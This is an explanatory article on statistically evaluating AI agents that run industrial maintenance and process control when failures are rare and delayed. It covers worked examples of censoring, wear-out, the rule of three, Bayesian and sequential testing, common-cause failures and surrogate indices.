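# Evaluating autonomous maintenance and process agents when failures are rare and consequences delayed

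## What maintenance and process agents do, and why their mistakes show late

Industrial maintenance keeps equipment such as pumps, chillers and trains working by inspecting, servicing, repairing and eventually replacing it. Process control sets how hard the equipment runs. People have long used software to help with both, and in some plants AI systems have begun to take over the decisions.

A maintenance agent is an AI system that decides when crews inspect, repair or replace equipment, or makes recommendations about this that get little review. A process agent is an AI system that sets a plant's operating conditions, such as temperatures, flows and loads. It is hard for the plant's owner to tell a good agent from a bad one, because a bad decision may do no visible harm for months, or may matter only in a failure that happens once in thousands of machine-years.

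### Agents in use and on sale

Since 2022, a process agent has been running a distillation tower at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the tower's liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The agent, a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a reward), now adjusts them. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which the controller's supplier, Yokogawa, sponsored, describes a slow handover. Engineers first trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data. Operators then spent six months reading its suggestions and typing in the ones they accepted. In January 2022 it took direct control for 35 days, within rule-based limits and with the plant's ordinary alarms and interlocks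 active, and no operator had to step in.

ENEOS says the system has worked for more than four years and used about 40% less steam in its first year than manual control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff say the agent sometimes moves the valves in ways no human would think of. One recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could switch it off. All of this information comes from Yokogawa, the supplier, and ENEOS, its customer.

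Newer products are designed for the whole control room. In June, after a proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, Honeywell (2026) announced Experion Cognition, a platform that makes recommendations and automated decisions. The company planned to sell it from the third quarter. The announcement's only performance figure is that, in several pilots, the platform made its predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm.

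A typical maintenance agent reads sensor data, alerts and past work orders (instructions to a crew for work on a particular machine) and proposes new work orders. In *Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management* (2026), Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya describe one that their employer, IBM, uses at a data centre in Poughkeepsie, New York, and has built into its maintenance software, Maximo. A language model writes and runs code to answer requests, such as which chiller repairs to bundle together, and sends recommended work orders to a person for approval. Site engineers reported diagnosing faults 25 to 40% faster and having fewer unplanned outages. Stakeholders still asked for validation over a longer period and for comparison with simpler tools.

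Outsiders often can't easily tell how much difference human approval makes. Siemens' *AI-powered pit stops for trains*, an undated company account, describes the depot of the Rhein-Ruhr-Express, a fleet of 84 regional trains in western Germany. AI issues 80% of the work orders there, and a person decides whether each one goes ahead. Siemens doesn't say how often that person refuses. If they almost never do, the software is in effect making the decision.

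Vendors mostly advertise what a customer can measure within weeks. SAP claims that its *Maintenance Planner Agent*, which suggests changes to maintenance schedules, raises planners' productivity by 40% and cuts unplanned downtime by 1%. A planner's weekly output is easy to count, but a change in downtime, which planners are there to prevent, takes far longer to show.

### Policies, windows and censoring

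Preventive maintenance is work done to avert a failure, and corrective maintenance is repair after one. Preventive work traditionally follows the calendar or the manufacturer's guidelines, regardless of the machine's condition. Condition-based maintenance is preventive work done when a sign, such as rising vibration or falling oil pressure, suggests degradation. Degradation is a gradual loss of condition that ends in failure if nobody intervenes.

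A policy is a rule for choosing between these based on what is known about the machine. "Replace the seal every 24 months" and "replace the seal when vibration passes a set limit" are both policies. An agent also has a policy, but it is too complex to state as a short rule.

Evaluators judge a policy over an evaluation window, the period in which its results count. The window's timing within the year can matter as much as its length. Zhou and colleagues plot the 2017 maintenance jobs for one chiller at Poughkeepsie. Preventive jobs were evenly spaced through the year, while corrective jobs clustered in the summer months, which they attribute to the heavier load. An agent evaluated on that chiller from October to March would look better than it was, because the window would miss the summer.

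Whatever the window, most machines will still be running when it ends. Their failure times are censored, meaning that the evaluator knows only that they had not failed when observation or use stopped. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists censoring among the typical problems of reliability data. Suppose that two of 200 pumps fail during a one-year window. An analyst who averaged only those two ages at failure would conclude that pumps last less than a year. The other 198 have each lasted more than a year, by an unknown amount, and a sound estimate has to account for them.

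### Wear-out, and a fleet of 200 pumps

The failure rate is the expected number of failures per machine per unit of time. (NIST uses the term only for parts that nobody repairs, and uses "repair rate" for machines that go back into service. For the pumps below, the two rates are equal at every age.) The failure rate often follows a bathtub curve as a machine ages. It is high for the first weeks or months, stays level for most of the machine's life, and rises as materials wear out.

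Engineers commonly describe the rising part with the Weibull distribution, which has two parameters, a shape and a scale. Its cumulative failure function is

H(t) = (t / scale)^shape

H(t) is the failure rate added up from new to age t. The probability that a unit has failed by then is 1 − e^(−H(t)). NIST's worked example is a car fuel pump with shape 1.5 and scale 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, a pump runs for 4,000 hours in five years. H is then (4,000/8,000)^1.5, or about 0.35, so about 30% of the pumps will have failed.

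The failure rate is proportional to t^(shape − 1), so the shape determines how the rate changes with age. At shape 1 the rate is constant, and replacing an old part with a new one achieves nothing. Above 1 the rate rises with age, but much equipment doesn't follow this pattern. When US airlines studied their jets in service in the 1960s, they found that assuming a fixed service life for each component was wrong in nearly every case, so wear-out needs to be checked part by part. Where parts do wear out, early results can be badly misleading.

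In an invented fleet of 200 new pumps with shape 3 and scale 5 years, the crew fixes only what broke when a pump fails and leaves the rest of the pump as worn as it was. A repaired pump therefore fails at the same rate as a pump of the same age that has never failed. Because this rate depends on age and not on past failures, the expected number of failures per pump by age t is H(t). By year one that is (1/5)^3, or 0.008.

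| End of year | Expected failures per pump so far | Expected failures in the fleet so far | Of these, in the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 43.2 | 30.4 |
| 4 | 0.512 | 102.4 | 59.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 200 | 97.6 |

Nearly half of the failures come in the fifth year. A manager who took the first year's 1.6 as a steady rate would budget for eight failures over five years, and the expected number is 200. (An average of 1.0 per pump does not mean one each. About 74 of the pumps would reach year five without a failure, and others would have had two or three.)

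Supervisors monitor such equipment on screens that cover much shorter periods. Oracle's *AI Agentic App*, the documentation for a maintenance workspace that proposes repairs, parts orders and staffing, lists several displays, and the one that goes back furthest covers 90 days. The chance that even one of the 200 pumps fails in the first three months is about one in forty.

### Four difficulties that need different remedies

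The rarity of failures and their delay are separate problems, though people often call failures "rare and delayed" as if that were one problem. Together they tend to obscure two further difficulties.

When failures are rare, it is hard to tell whether an agent has reduced them. Suppose an agent halves the failure rate of the 200 pumps, so that the expected number of failures in the first year falls from 1.6 to 0.8. The probability of exactly one failure that year is then 36%, compared with 32% if the agent had changed nothing, so seeing one failure is almost no evidence either way. More machines would help. Ten such fleets would have 8 expected failures instead of 16, and a difference of that size might be detectable. NIST calls it the paradox of reliability analysis that the better a product is, the harder it becomes to collect the failures needed to prove it.

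Testing an agent on more machines doesn't make delayed failures appear sooner. If an agent cancelled the greasing of every pump, and a dry bearing took two years to seize, there would eventually be many failures, but a one-year trial on ten thousand pumps would miss them all. Catching them would require a longer trial or an early measurement that reliably correlates with later failure. Real maintenance horizons are longer than in this example. Siemens says its train system can foresee problems up to several months ahead, but each train has its general inspection every eight years, and the company's contract for the fleet runs until 2050. Failures can also be rare without being delayed, as when a valve setting bursts a pipe within minutes, but only under a combination of conditions that the plant meets once in decades.

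Damage can also be hidden. A process agent might cut the flow in a cooling circuit to save pumping energy, and every temperature might stay within limits while deposits build up inside the tubes, where there is no sensor. Routine readings may give some warning of a failure that is delayed but not hidden. In this case they look normal until the failure, and a longer run of good readings increases false confidence.

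The ENEOS tower trial gave much more evidence about the immediate effects of adjustments than about slow wear. At the operators' old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, the 35-day trial allowed about 3,360 adjustments, and changes in the tower's level showed fairly quickly whether they had worked. The trial gave only 35 days of evidence about wear in the valves and the tower. According to the company, as reported by Control Global, the system has since gone through regular shutdowns and maintenance without problems related to the model. That is useful evidence, but it is much less specific than the figure for steam.

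The remaining difficulty is that earlier maintenance has shaped the data. If crews change a pump's bearings whenever vibration passes a limit, the archive will contain many high readings and hardly any failures after them. A program that learns from this archive, or an analyst who uses it to test an agent, may treat high vibration as harmless. Data from more pumps and more years will make this wrong conclusion look better supported, as long as the crews keep changing bearings at the limit. Public datasets rarely include the work orders that would explain the missing failures. In *AssetOpsBench*, a set of test tasks for industrial agents, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reviewed a catalogue of 135 public industrial datasets and found only one with any work-order or operational context.

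### The contrast with a coding task

Much of the current testing of AI agents comes from software, where these problems are less severe. Patel and colleagues mention SWE-bench among the benchmarks that are rigorous for digital work but omit what is specific to industry. In SWE-bench, an agent has to repair a real fault from a software project. The grader then runs the project's tests on the repaired code, and they pass or fail, usually within minutes. An agent can be tested on a few hundred faults in about a day.

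Software tests have gaps, and a repair that passes them can still cause trouble a year later, so coding agents differ from maintenance and process agents only in degree on delayed and hidden damage. But the grader of a coding task can also restore the original code and give the same fault to another agent or a person. Nobody can return a pump to new condition after three years under one policy and run it through the same three years under another.

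## What few or no failures can prove

Suppose that an agent takes over the maintenance of 200 pumps, a year passes without a failure, and the owner concludes that the agent is as safe as the crew it replaced. That conclusion rests on five premises:

- If a pump had failed, the owner would know.
- A clean year shows that pumps seldom fail under the agent.
- They failed at least as often under the crew.
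- They will fail no more often in later years.
- A year is long enough to show the failures that cost the most.

A pump that stops is hard to miss, so the owner would probably know. But medical researchers have long dealt with reports that nothing went wrong, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool trial results, recommends also asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Two hundred pumps for one year is very little observation.

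The premise about later years is false wherever parts wear out or mistakes take time to cause damage. The calculations below mostly assume that it holds and that the failure rate is constant, but the argument fails even under those assumptions.

### The rule of three

If pumps fail independently at a constant rate of λ failures per machine-year, the probability of seeing no failures in n machine-years is e^(−λn). A high rate makes a clean record unlikely. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

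e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after zero failures in n machine-years. For 200 pump-years without a failure, the bound is 1.5% a year, so the record rules out only higher rates. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

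Whether 1.5% is good depends on the crew. Say that under the crew these pumps failed at a rate of 2 per 1,000 machine-years, or 0.2% a year. (They are sturdier than the invented pumps of the previous section, and they don't wear out.) The owner would then expect 0.4 failures a year from the whole fleet, and a clean year is likely under a wide range of agents:

| Failure rate under the agent | Chance that 200 pumps have a clean year |
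|---|---|
| 0.1% a year (half the crew's) | 82% |
| 0.2% (the same) | 67% |
| 0.4% (double) | 45% |
| 1% (five times) | 14% |
| 1.5% | 5% |

An agent that doubled the crew's failure rate would still go a year without a failure almost half the time. Someone who at first thought the agent was equally likely to have the same failure rate as the crew or twice that rate should, after one year without a failure, favor "the same" by only about 60 to 40.

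To bring the upper bound down to the crew's 0.2%, the owner needs 1,500 pump-years without a failure, which would take the fleet seven and a half years. But an agent exactly as good as the crew would have only a 5% chance of achieving that record, and an agent twice as good would have a 22% chance. An owner who required it would therefore reject most agents that deserve to pass.

The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, points out that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. Likewise, "up to 1.5% a year" doesn't mean that the agent's pumps probably fail at close to that rate.

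### Detecting a doubled failure rate

A fairer test allows some failures and checks whether there are too many. Its designer has to choose two error rates. Here, the test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time when the failure rate hasn't changed, and it must detect a doubling of that rate 80% of the time (80% power). The test is one-sided because it checks only for an increase.

The required exposure follows from a convenient fact about counts of independent events: the square root of such a count has a standard deviation of about ½, whatever its average. Let E be the number of failures expected at the old rate. Doubling the rate moves the square root from √E to √(2E), a gap of 0.414 √E. For the two error rates above, the gap has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard deviations. If the owner knows the crew's rate from long records, only the agent's count varies, so

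0.414 √E = 2.49 × 0.5, which gives E ≈ 9

If the owner also has to estimate the crew's rate from a second group of pumps that the crew still maintains, both counts vary. The standard deviation of the difference is then 0.707, and E comes to about 18 in each group.

| | Crew's rate known | Both rates estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Failures expected at the old rate | 9 | 18 per group |
| Machine-years, at 2 failures per 1,000 | 4,500 | 9,000 per group |
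| Time needed with 200 pumps per group | 22.5 years | 45 years |

When the crew's failure rate is known, the test raises an alarm at 15 or more failures. Exact calculation gives a 4% false alarm rate and a 79% chance of detecting a doubled failure rate, so the approximation is good. Showing that an agent has *halved* the failure rate, which is closer to what vendors promise, takes twice the exposure in either design.

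No single plant has this many pumps to spare. A vendor with customers at a hundred plants might reach that number by combining their data, if the customers recorded failures in the same way and agreed to share the records.

### Rare disasters and expected cost

Counting failures treats them all alike, but a few can cost more than all the others together. Suppose each pump has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a fire that costs $100 million. The expected loss is $10,000 per pump-year, which could easily exceed the pump's whole maintenance budget. Yet there is about a 90% chance of seeing no fires in 1,000 pump-years.

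Suppose an agent saves $3,000 per pump-year by postponing work, but the postponement doubles the chance of a fire. On average, the owner then has a net loss of $7,000 per pump-year. Yet after 1,000 pump-years, there is an 82% chance that the owner has saved $3 million and had no fire. By the rule of three, that record would rule out only fire rates above 0.3% a year, a rate at which the expected loss is $300,000 per pump-year. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 pump-years without a fire.

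An owner can instead argue from engineering that a fire needs several unlikely things to go wrong together. The largest part of the risk may then be the chance that this argument is mistaken. Strigini (2025) gave an example at a workshop on dependable computing. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in 10 million per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of one in 100, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the models that the certifiers got wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which such assessments were badly wrong, and want risk assessments to include this doubt explicitly.

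### The limits of testing

Computer scientists faced this problem decades ago, when software began to control aircraft. Civil aviation usually required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Two 1993 papers argued that testing could not demonstrate so low a rate.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, calculated how long it takes to observe failures in testing. If n copies of a system run at once and the tester replaces each copy that fails, the expected time until the r-th failure is the mean time to failure multiplied by r/n. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing in a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. The first failure therefore takes 1.1 million years on average with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure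 is also far too few for a precise estimate.

They called a system "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. The ordinary pump failure rate in the example, 2 per 1,000 machine-years or about 2.3 per 10 million hours, is just above that limit. The fire rate is far below it.

Fixing faults as they appear helps less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program that failed less often with each bug removed. They estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years, because it would so rarely cause a failure.

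In one of their calculations, testing is slow because of the number of decisions a system makes per hour, and a flight computer makes at least ten a second. The test time falls to 16 days for a system that decides once a month, if a tester can run through each decision in a tenth of a second. Maintenance agents also decide slowly, but the tester has to know whether each decision was right, and it may take two years to learn whether a pump needed its new bearing. A simulator can supply an answer sooner, but the result is then only as good as the simulator.

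Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution for what the assessor believes before the test) and updates it on the results. For an assessor who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, the chance of a further time t without failure, after a time t₀ without failure, is

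t₀ / (t₀ + t)

With no other information, a fleet that has run for a time t₀ without failure has an even chance of running for another t₀ without failure. After a year without failure, its owner should therefore give even odds of another. An assessor would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more.

Other evidence can raise the odds, but Littlewood and Strigini found it weaker than people suppose. If a vendor's previous n products all met their target, an assessor with no other knowledge would put the probability that the next one will at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. Even this assumes that the ninth product is similar to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. They concluded that an assessor who wants to be very confident after a test of practical length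 must be nearly that confident before it starts.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and others developed, is one way to base the initial confidence on evidence and stop people from inventing it. The assessor states only the few beliefs for which there is evidence, then takes the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

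Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for self-driving cars. The assessor needs an engineering goal ε, which is a failure rate the designers tried to achieve, and a prior confidence θ that they achieved it. (There is also a floor under the failure rate, which makes no difference when the test is clean.) The claim to support is that the true rate is below some less demanding bound p. After n failure-free miles, the lowest confidence in that claim that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs is approximately

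θ e^(−εn) / [θ e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) e^(−pn)]

In the worst case, either the car just meets the goal or its failure rate is just above p. A car with a much higher failure rate would probably have crashed during the test, so a car that narrowly misses the claim is the hardest to detect.

To show with 95% confidence that a car kills no more often than human drivers in the United States, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues needed 69 million if the assessor was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million if the assessor was only 10% confident. The same formula works for the pumps. Let the claim be that the failure rate is below the crew's 2 per 1,000 machine-years, and the goal a tenth of that:

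| Prior confidence that the agent meets the goal | Clean pump-years needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,860 |
| 50% | 1,640 |
| 90% | 415 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three required 1,500, so the method can save a lot of testing, but only for an owner who was already nearly convinced. In the bottom row, the test contributes nothing.

For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. Process agents often have comparable safeguards, such as the rule-based limits and interlocks at the ENEOS tower. These guard against a dangerous level or temperature in the next few minutes, but they give little reason for confidence about corrosion or about a service that an agent has put off for three years.

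The method also requires more evidence than a standard uniform prior once a failure has occurred. In one example with a single death, it required 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under the uniform prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) made a similar comparison for software that acts only on demand. To show a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly, a uniform prior required 4,602 demands without failure. The least favourable prior that agreed with it on a few stated probabilities required 46,861. Both priors are defensible, so this tenfold difference shows that what a failure-free record can prove depends heavily on the choice of prior.

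*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that assessors should be candid rather than conservative. They should put everything they know into the prior and use the whole resulting distribution, because a cautious bound can distort later calculations that use it. An owner who stocked spare parts for the upper bound of 1.5% a year would prepare for three failures annually, when experience with the crew suggests 0.4. The argument seems right for budgeting but is less persuasive for deciding whether to switch on an agent, because the vendor often supplies the information that goes into the prior. Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing their worst-case prior for a different question, since a prior that is pessimistic about one quantity can be optimistic about another.

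#### Changing the agent or the plant

Software vendors update their products, and an update may make earlier evidence irrelevant. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Zhao and colleagues asked how many new miles an updated car needs if the old version drove 69 million without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed in the first place. (The old version had the benefit of a strong belief that it met the engineering goal. For the new one, the assessor has only the belief that it is probably no worse.)

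The same difficulty arises when an unchanged system moves to new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven through winter and is about to drive through summer. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. Evidence from one plant might lose as much value at another, or more, because two plants can differ more than two seasons in one city.

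Poor records weaken the evidence further. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record when a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or braked unnecessarily. Even an assessor who tried to use such logs cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A work order that records only "pump stopped, restarted" also omits the type of failure.

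#### Expanding in stages

The method's most practical use may be deciding how fast to expand. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) replaces the question "what is the failure rate?" with "how much longer can this run before the chance of an accident becomes unacceptable?" If the assessor starts 92% confident that the system has no dangerous fault, any period of safe operation supports 95% confidence that the next period, five times as long, will also be safe. Two safe months of a pilot would then justify ten more. If the assessor starts at 50%, the same two months justify about 12 more days.

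Those figures are for a fleet of constant size. If the owner keeps adding machines at a steady rate, the fleet will accumulate operating time faster than it did in the past, and the multiple of five falls to about 1.45 in calendar time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification in similar terms. Regulators can't predict a model's whole life from its test flights, but they need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet's operation, which then provide evidence for the next six.

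The scheme counts each period as safe as soon as it ends, which is a serious weakness for a maintenance agent. The owner of the agent that cancelled all greasing would expand its use several times before the first bearing seized. The stages have to be longer than the delay before failures appear, or the owner needs a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the later failure.

### Looking at the results more than once

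The owner of the pumps will check the results every month instead of waiting 22 years, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the owner looks three times, after 1,500, 3,000 and 4,500 machine-years, and raises the alarm if the total number of failures has reached 7, 11 or 15 respectively. Each limit alone has a false alarm rate below 5%, but the combined rate is 7.8%, nearly double the rate for the final look alone. With normally distributed data, testing at the 5% level on each of ten looks gives a combined false alarm rate of about 19%. An owner who kept checking forever at the 5% level would be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

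Sequential tests solve this by setting the limits with the repeated looks in mind. The classic one, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far. For a doubled rate against an unchanged one, the ratio is

2^k × e^(−E)

where k is the number of failures so far and E is the number that the old rate predicts by now. Each failure doubles the ratio, and time without failures shrinks it. For the error rates used above, the owner stops and declares the agent worse when the ratio reaches 16, and stops and accepts it when the ratio falls to 0.21. In between, the test continues.

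On average this takes about 2,200 machine-years if the rate is unchanged and 2,500 if it has doubled, roughly half the 4,500 needed for the fixed test. A single run can take longer. If the owner only wants an alarm and raises the upper limit to 20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, even with daily checks.

With no failures, the ratio reaches 0.21 after about 780 machine-years. That takes nearly four years with 200 pumps, but only four weeks for a vendor with 10,000. After those four weeks, the test would clear an agent that had cancelled all greasing, long before a bearing could run dry. The formula for E assumes that a worse policy causes more failures immediately, so the owner has to wait until the delay has passed before starting to count.

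When a failure does occur, the vendor will probably fix the cause and ask to start the count again from zero. As Salako and Muhammad recount, Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is safer to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the fix changed nothing, when working out how much more testing the software needs.

### Failures with a common cause

These calculations treat failures as independent. That may be roughly true with a human crew, since different people service different pumps and make different mistakes. An agent applies one policy to every pump, so if it misreads a sensor after an update, it makes the same mistake on all of them.

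The simplest effect is that failures occur in groups. If each cause makes four pumps fail, 36 failures provide only as much information as nine independent ones. The test with a known crew rate then needs 18,000 machine-years instead of 4,500.

A record without failures is weaker evidence about failures that affect many pumps at once. If an agent maintains 200 pumps at ten plants for a year and none fails, that gives 200 pump-years of evidence about faults that affect one pump at a time, but only ten plant-years about events that affect a whole plant, such as the agent ordering a bad batch of oil. The rule of three bounds those events at 0.3 per plant per year, which offers little reassurance. For a flaw in the agent that would affect every plant at once, the evidence is one agent observed for one year, so the bound is three such events a year.

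More generally, when machines come in groups of m and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the number of machines divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 pumps per plant and a correlation of only 0.05, the 200 pumps count as about 103 independent ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

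Shared causes of failure matter most where a plant relies on backups. If a main pump and its standby each fail to start 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other pump, both fail about one time in 1,000. An agent that postpones the same service on both pumps for the same reason creates such a shared cause.

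Testing is unlikely to reveal that backups fail together more often than they would if they were independent. Butler and Finelli considered backup programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a thousand times worse, a hundred years of testing would still most likely show no joint failure. When researchers have used less reliable programs, so that joint failures were frequent enough to count, the assumption of independence has fit the results poorly. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence predicted. There is even less reason to expect independence from a main pump and its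 standby under the same agent, because they share a policy, while the 27 versions had different authors.

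## Judging decisions before their effects arrive

Suppose either of two agents could maintain the invented fleet of 200 pumps that wear out (shape 3, scale 5 years). One overhauls every pump at the end of each year, which costs $5,000 a pump and makes the pump as good as new. The other only repairs pumps that break. Each failure costs $50,000.

| End of year | Yearly overhauls: expected cost so far ($ million) | No overhauls: expected cost so far ($ million) |
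|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3.24 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 4.32 | 5.12 |
| 5 | 5.40 | 10.0 |

The neglectful agent looks better for three years. After the first year, its costs are less than one-thirteenth of the other agent's, and data from a larger fleet would only make an owner more confident in wrongly choosing it. By year five, that owner would have paid nearly twice as much as with the other agent.

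The owner can correct the accounts by charging each agent for the wear it leaves behind, or look for early measurements that predict the later failures, or do both.

### Charging for worn equipment

After three years the neglectful agent has spent $1.08 million less, but its pumps have three years of wear, while the other agent's are as good as new. The simplest way to price that difference is to charge the neglectful agent the $1 million it would cost to overhaul all 200 pumps. With this charge, the two agents tie after one year. The neglectful agent is $0.52 million ahead after two years, about level after three, and $1.8 million behind after four.

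The lead after two years is real, because these pumps don't need an overhaul every year. If the owner overhauls every T years, the expected cost per pump-year is

5,000/T + 400T²

which is lowest when T is about 22 months. The neglectful agent is right to skip the first overhaul, and goes wrong by skipping all the others.

The $1 million charge is right only if somebody then overhauls the pumps. If the agent stays and keeps neglecting them, each pump will have an expected 0.784 failures over the next two years, compared with 0.064 for a pump in as-new condition at the start of that period. The expected cost of the extra failures is $36,000 a pump, or $7.2 million for the fleet. The $1 million figure is fair for judging what the agent has done so far, since a competent successor would overhaul the pumps at once, but an owner deciding whether to keep the agent needs the $7.2 million figure.

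To estimate the charge, an analyst needs to know each machine's condition and what that condition will cost later. Second-hand prices, restoration quotes and the failure records of older machines can help, but a guess can easily undo the correction. Nordland (2023), in *Statistical policy learning with industrial applications*, credits every Maersk refrigerated container still in use at the end of the study with the sale price of one in working condition, however many repairs it has missed. A flat credit like that would leave the gap between the two pump agents unchanged. Book value would do the same if accountants depreciate a pump from its purchase date and ignore overhauls.

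The result also depends on the assumed wear-out curve. With a shape of 2 instead of 3, the $7.2 million falls to $4.8 million, and with a constant failure rate it falls to zero. A plant that has always overhauled its pumps every year has no data from pumps left longer with which to estimate the shape.

### Surrogates and the surrogate index

Age perfectly predicts the condition of the invented pumps, but the condition of real machines has to be measured. Vibration rises as a bearing wears, metal particles collect in the oil as gears wear down, and an ultrasonic gauge measures the remaining thickness of a pipe's wall. Any of these readings can serve as a surrogate for later failures.

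Wall thickness can be a very good early indicator of failure. A pipe that has 4 mm of metal to spare and loses 0.2 mm a year under the operators' settings will last 20 years. If a process agent runs it hotter and it loses 0.5 mm a year, it will last eight. A year of gauge readings could show the faster loss long before any leak. Thinning is how the pipe fails, so wall thickness is a more direct indicator than vibration, provided that the gauge sits where the metal is thinning.

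In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write it as

W ⊥ Y | S, X

Here W is the treatment (agent or crew), Y the later outcome, S the early readings and X what was known about the machine beforehand. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among pumps with the same history and the same readings, those under the agent must later fail exactly as often as those under the crew. If they do, the readings reflect everything the agent did that affects failure.

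A single reading will seldom meet this criterion. Athey and colleagues therefore combine several into a surrogate index, which is the expected later outcome given all of them:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The analyst estimates μ from older records that include both readings and later failures. The trial of the agent has readings but no failures yet, so the analyst calculates μ for each pump in it. If the owner assigned pumps to agent and crew at random, the estimated effect is simply

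average μ under the agent − average μ under the crew

Suppose older records show that each extra 1 mm/s of vibration goes with 0.03 more failures per pump over the next four years, and each extra 10 parts per million of iron in the oil goes with 0.02 more. After a year, the agent's pumps vibrate 0.5 mm/s less than the crew's but have 20 parts per million more iron. An index combining these effects predicts −0.015 + 0.04 = 0.025 more failures per pump, or five more across the fleet, costing $250,000. Without an index, the vendor and a sceptic could each cite only the measure that supports their case.

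The method rests on three assumptions:

- Chance, or known facts about the pumps, decided which ones the agent got.
- Prentice's criterion holds.
- The same readings predict the same later failures in the old records as in the trial. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

These data can't test the assumptions, because the old records don't cover the agent and the trial contains no failures. Comparability is especially doubtful in maintenance, because the crews' repairs have shaped the old records.

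Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomised trial whose long-term result was already known. The trial, of a job-training programme in Riverside, California, followed 5,445 welfare recipients for nine years. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. An index built from the first six quarters, using relationships learned at three other sites, gave an estimate of 6.1 points. The average effect in those six quarters was 11.7 points, so assuming it would last would have greatly overstated the long-term effect. But with only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points, so surrogates measured too early can also mislead.

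This is good evidence that an index can work, but it comes from one programme. Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a library of indices, each checked against several completed studies. A manufacturer with long records could do the same for each pump model.

#### How wrong an index can be

If the later outcome has no upper or lower limit and Prentice's criterion may fail by any amount, the data are consistent with an effect of any size, so the analyst has to assume a limit on the failure. If the probability of failure for pumps with identical readings differs by at most 2 percentage points between agent and crew, and the other assumptions hold, the index is off by at most 2 points. That error may be tolerable for pumps of which 20% fail during the period of interest, but it is far too large for the sturdier pumps of the previous section, which fail at 0.2% a year. *A Sensitivity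 Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) derives the range of effects that remains possible when nobody knows how strongly treatment and outcome are still linked after accounting for the surrogates.

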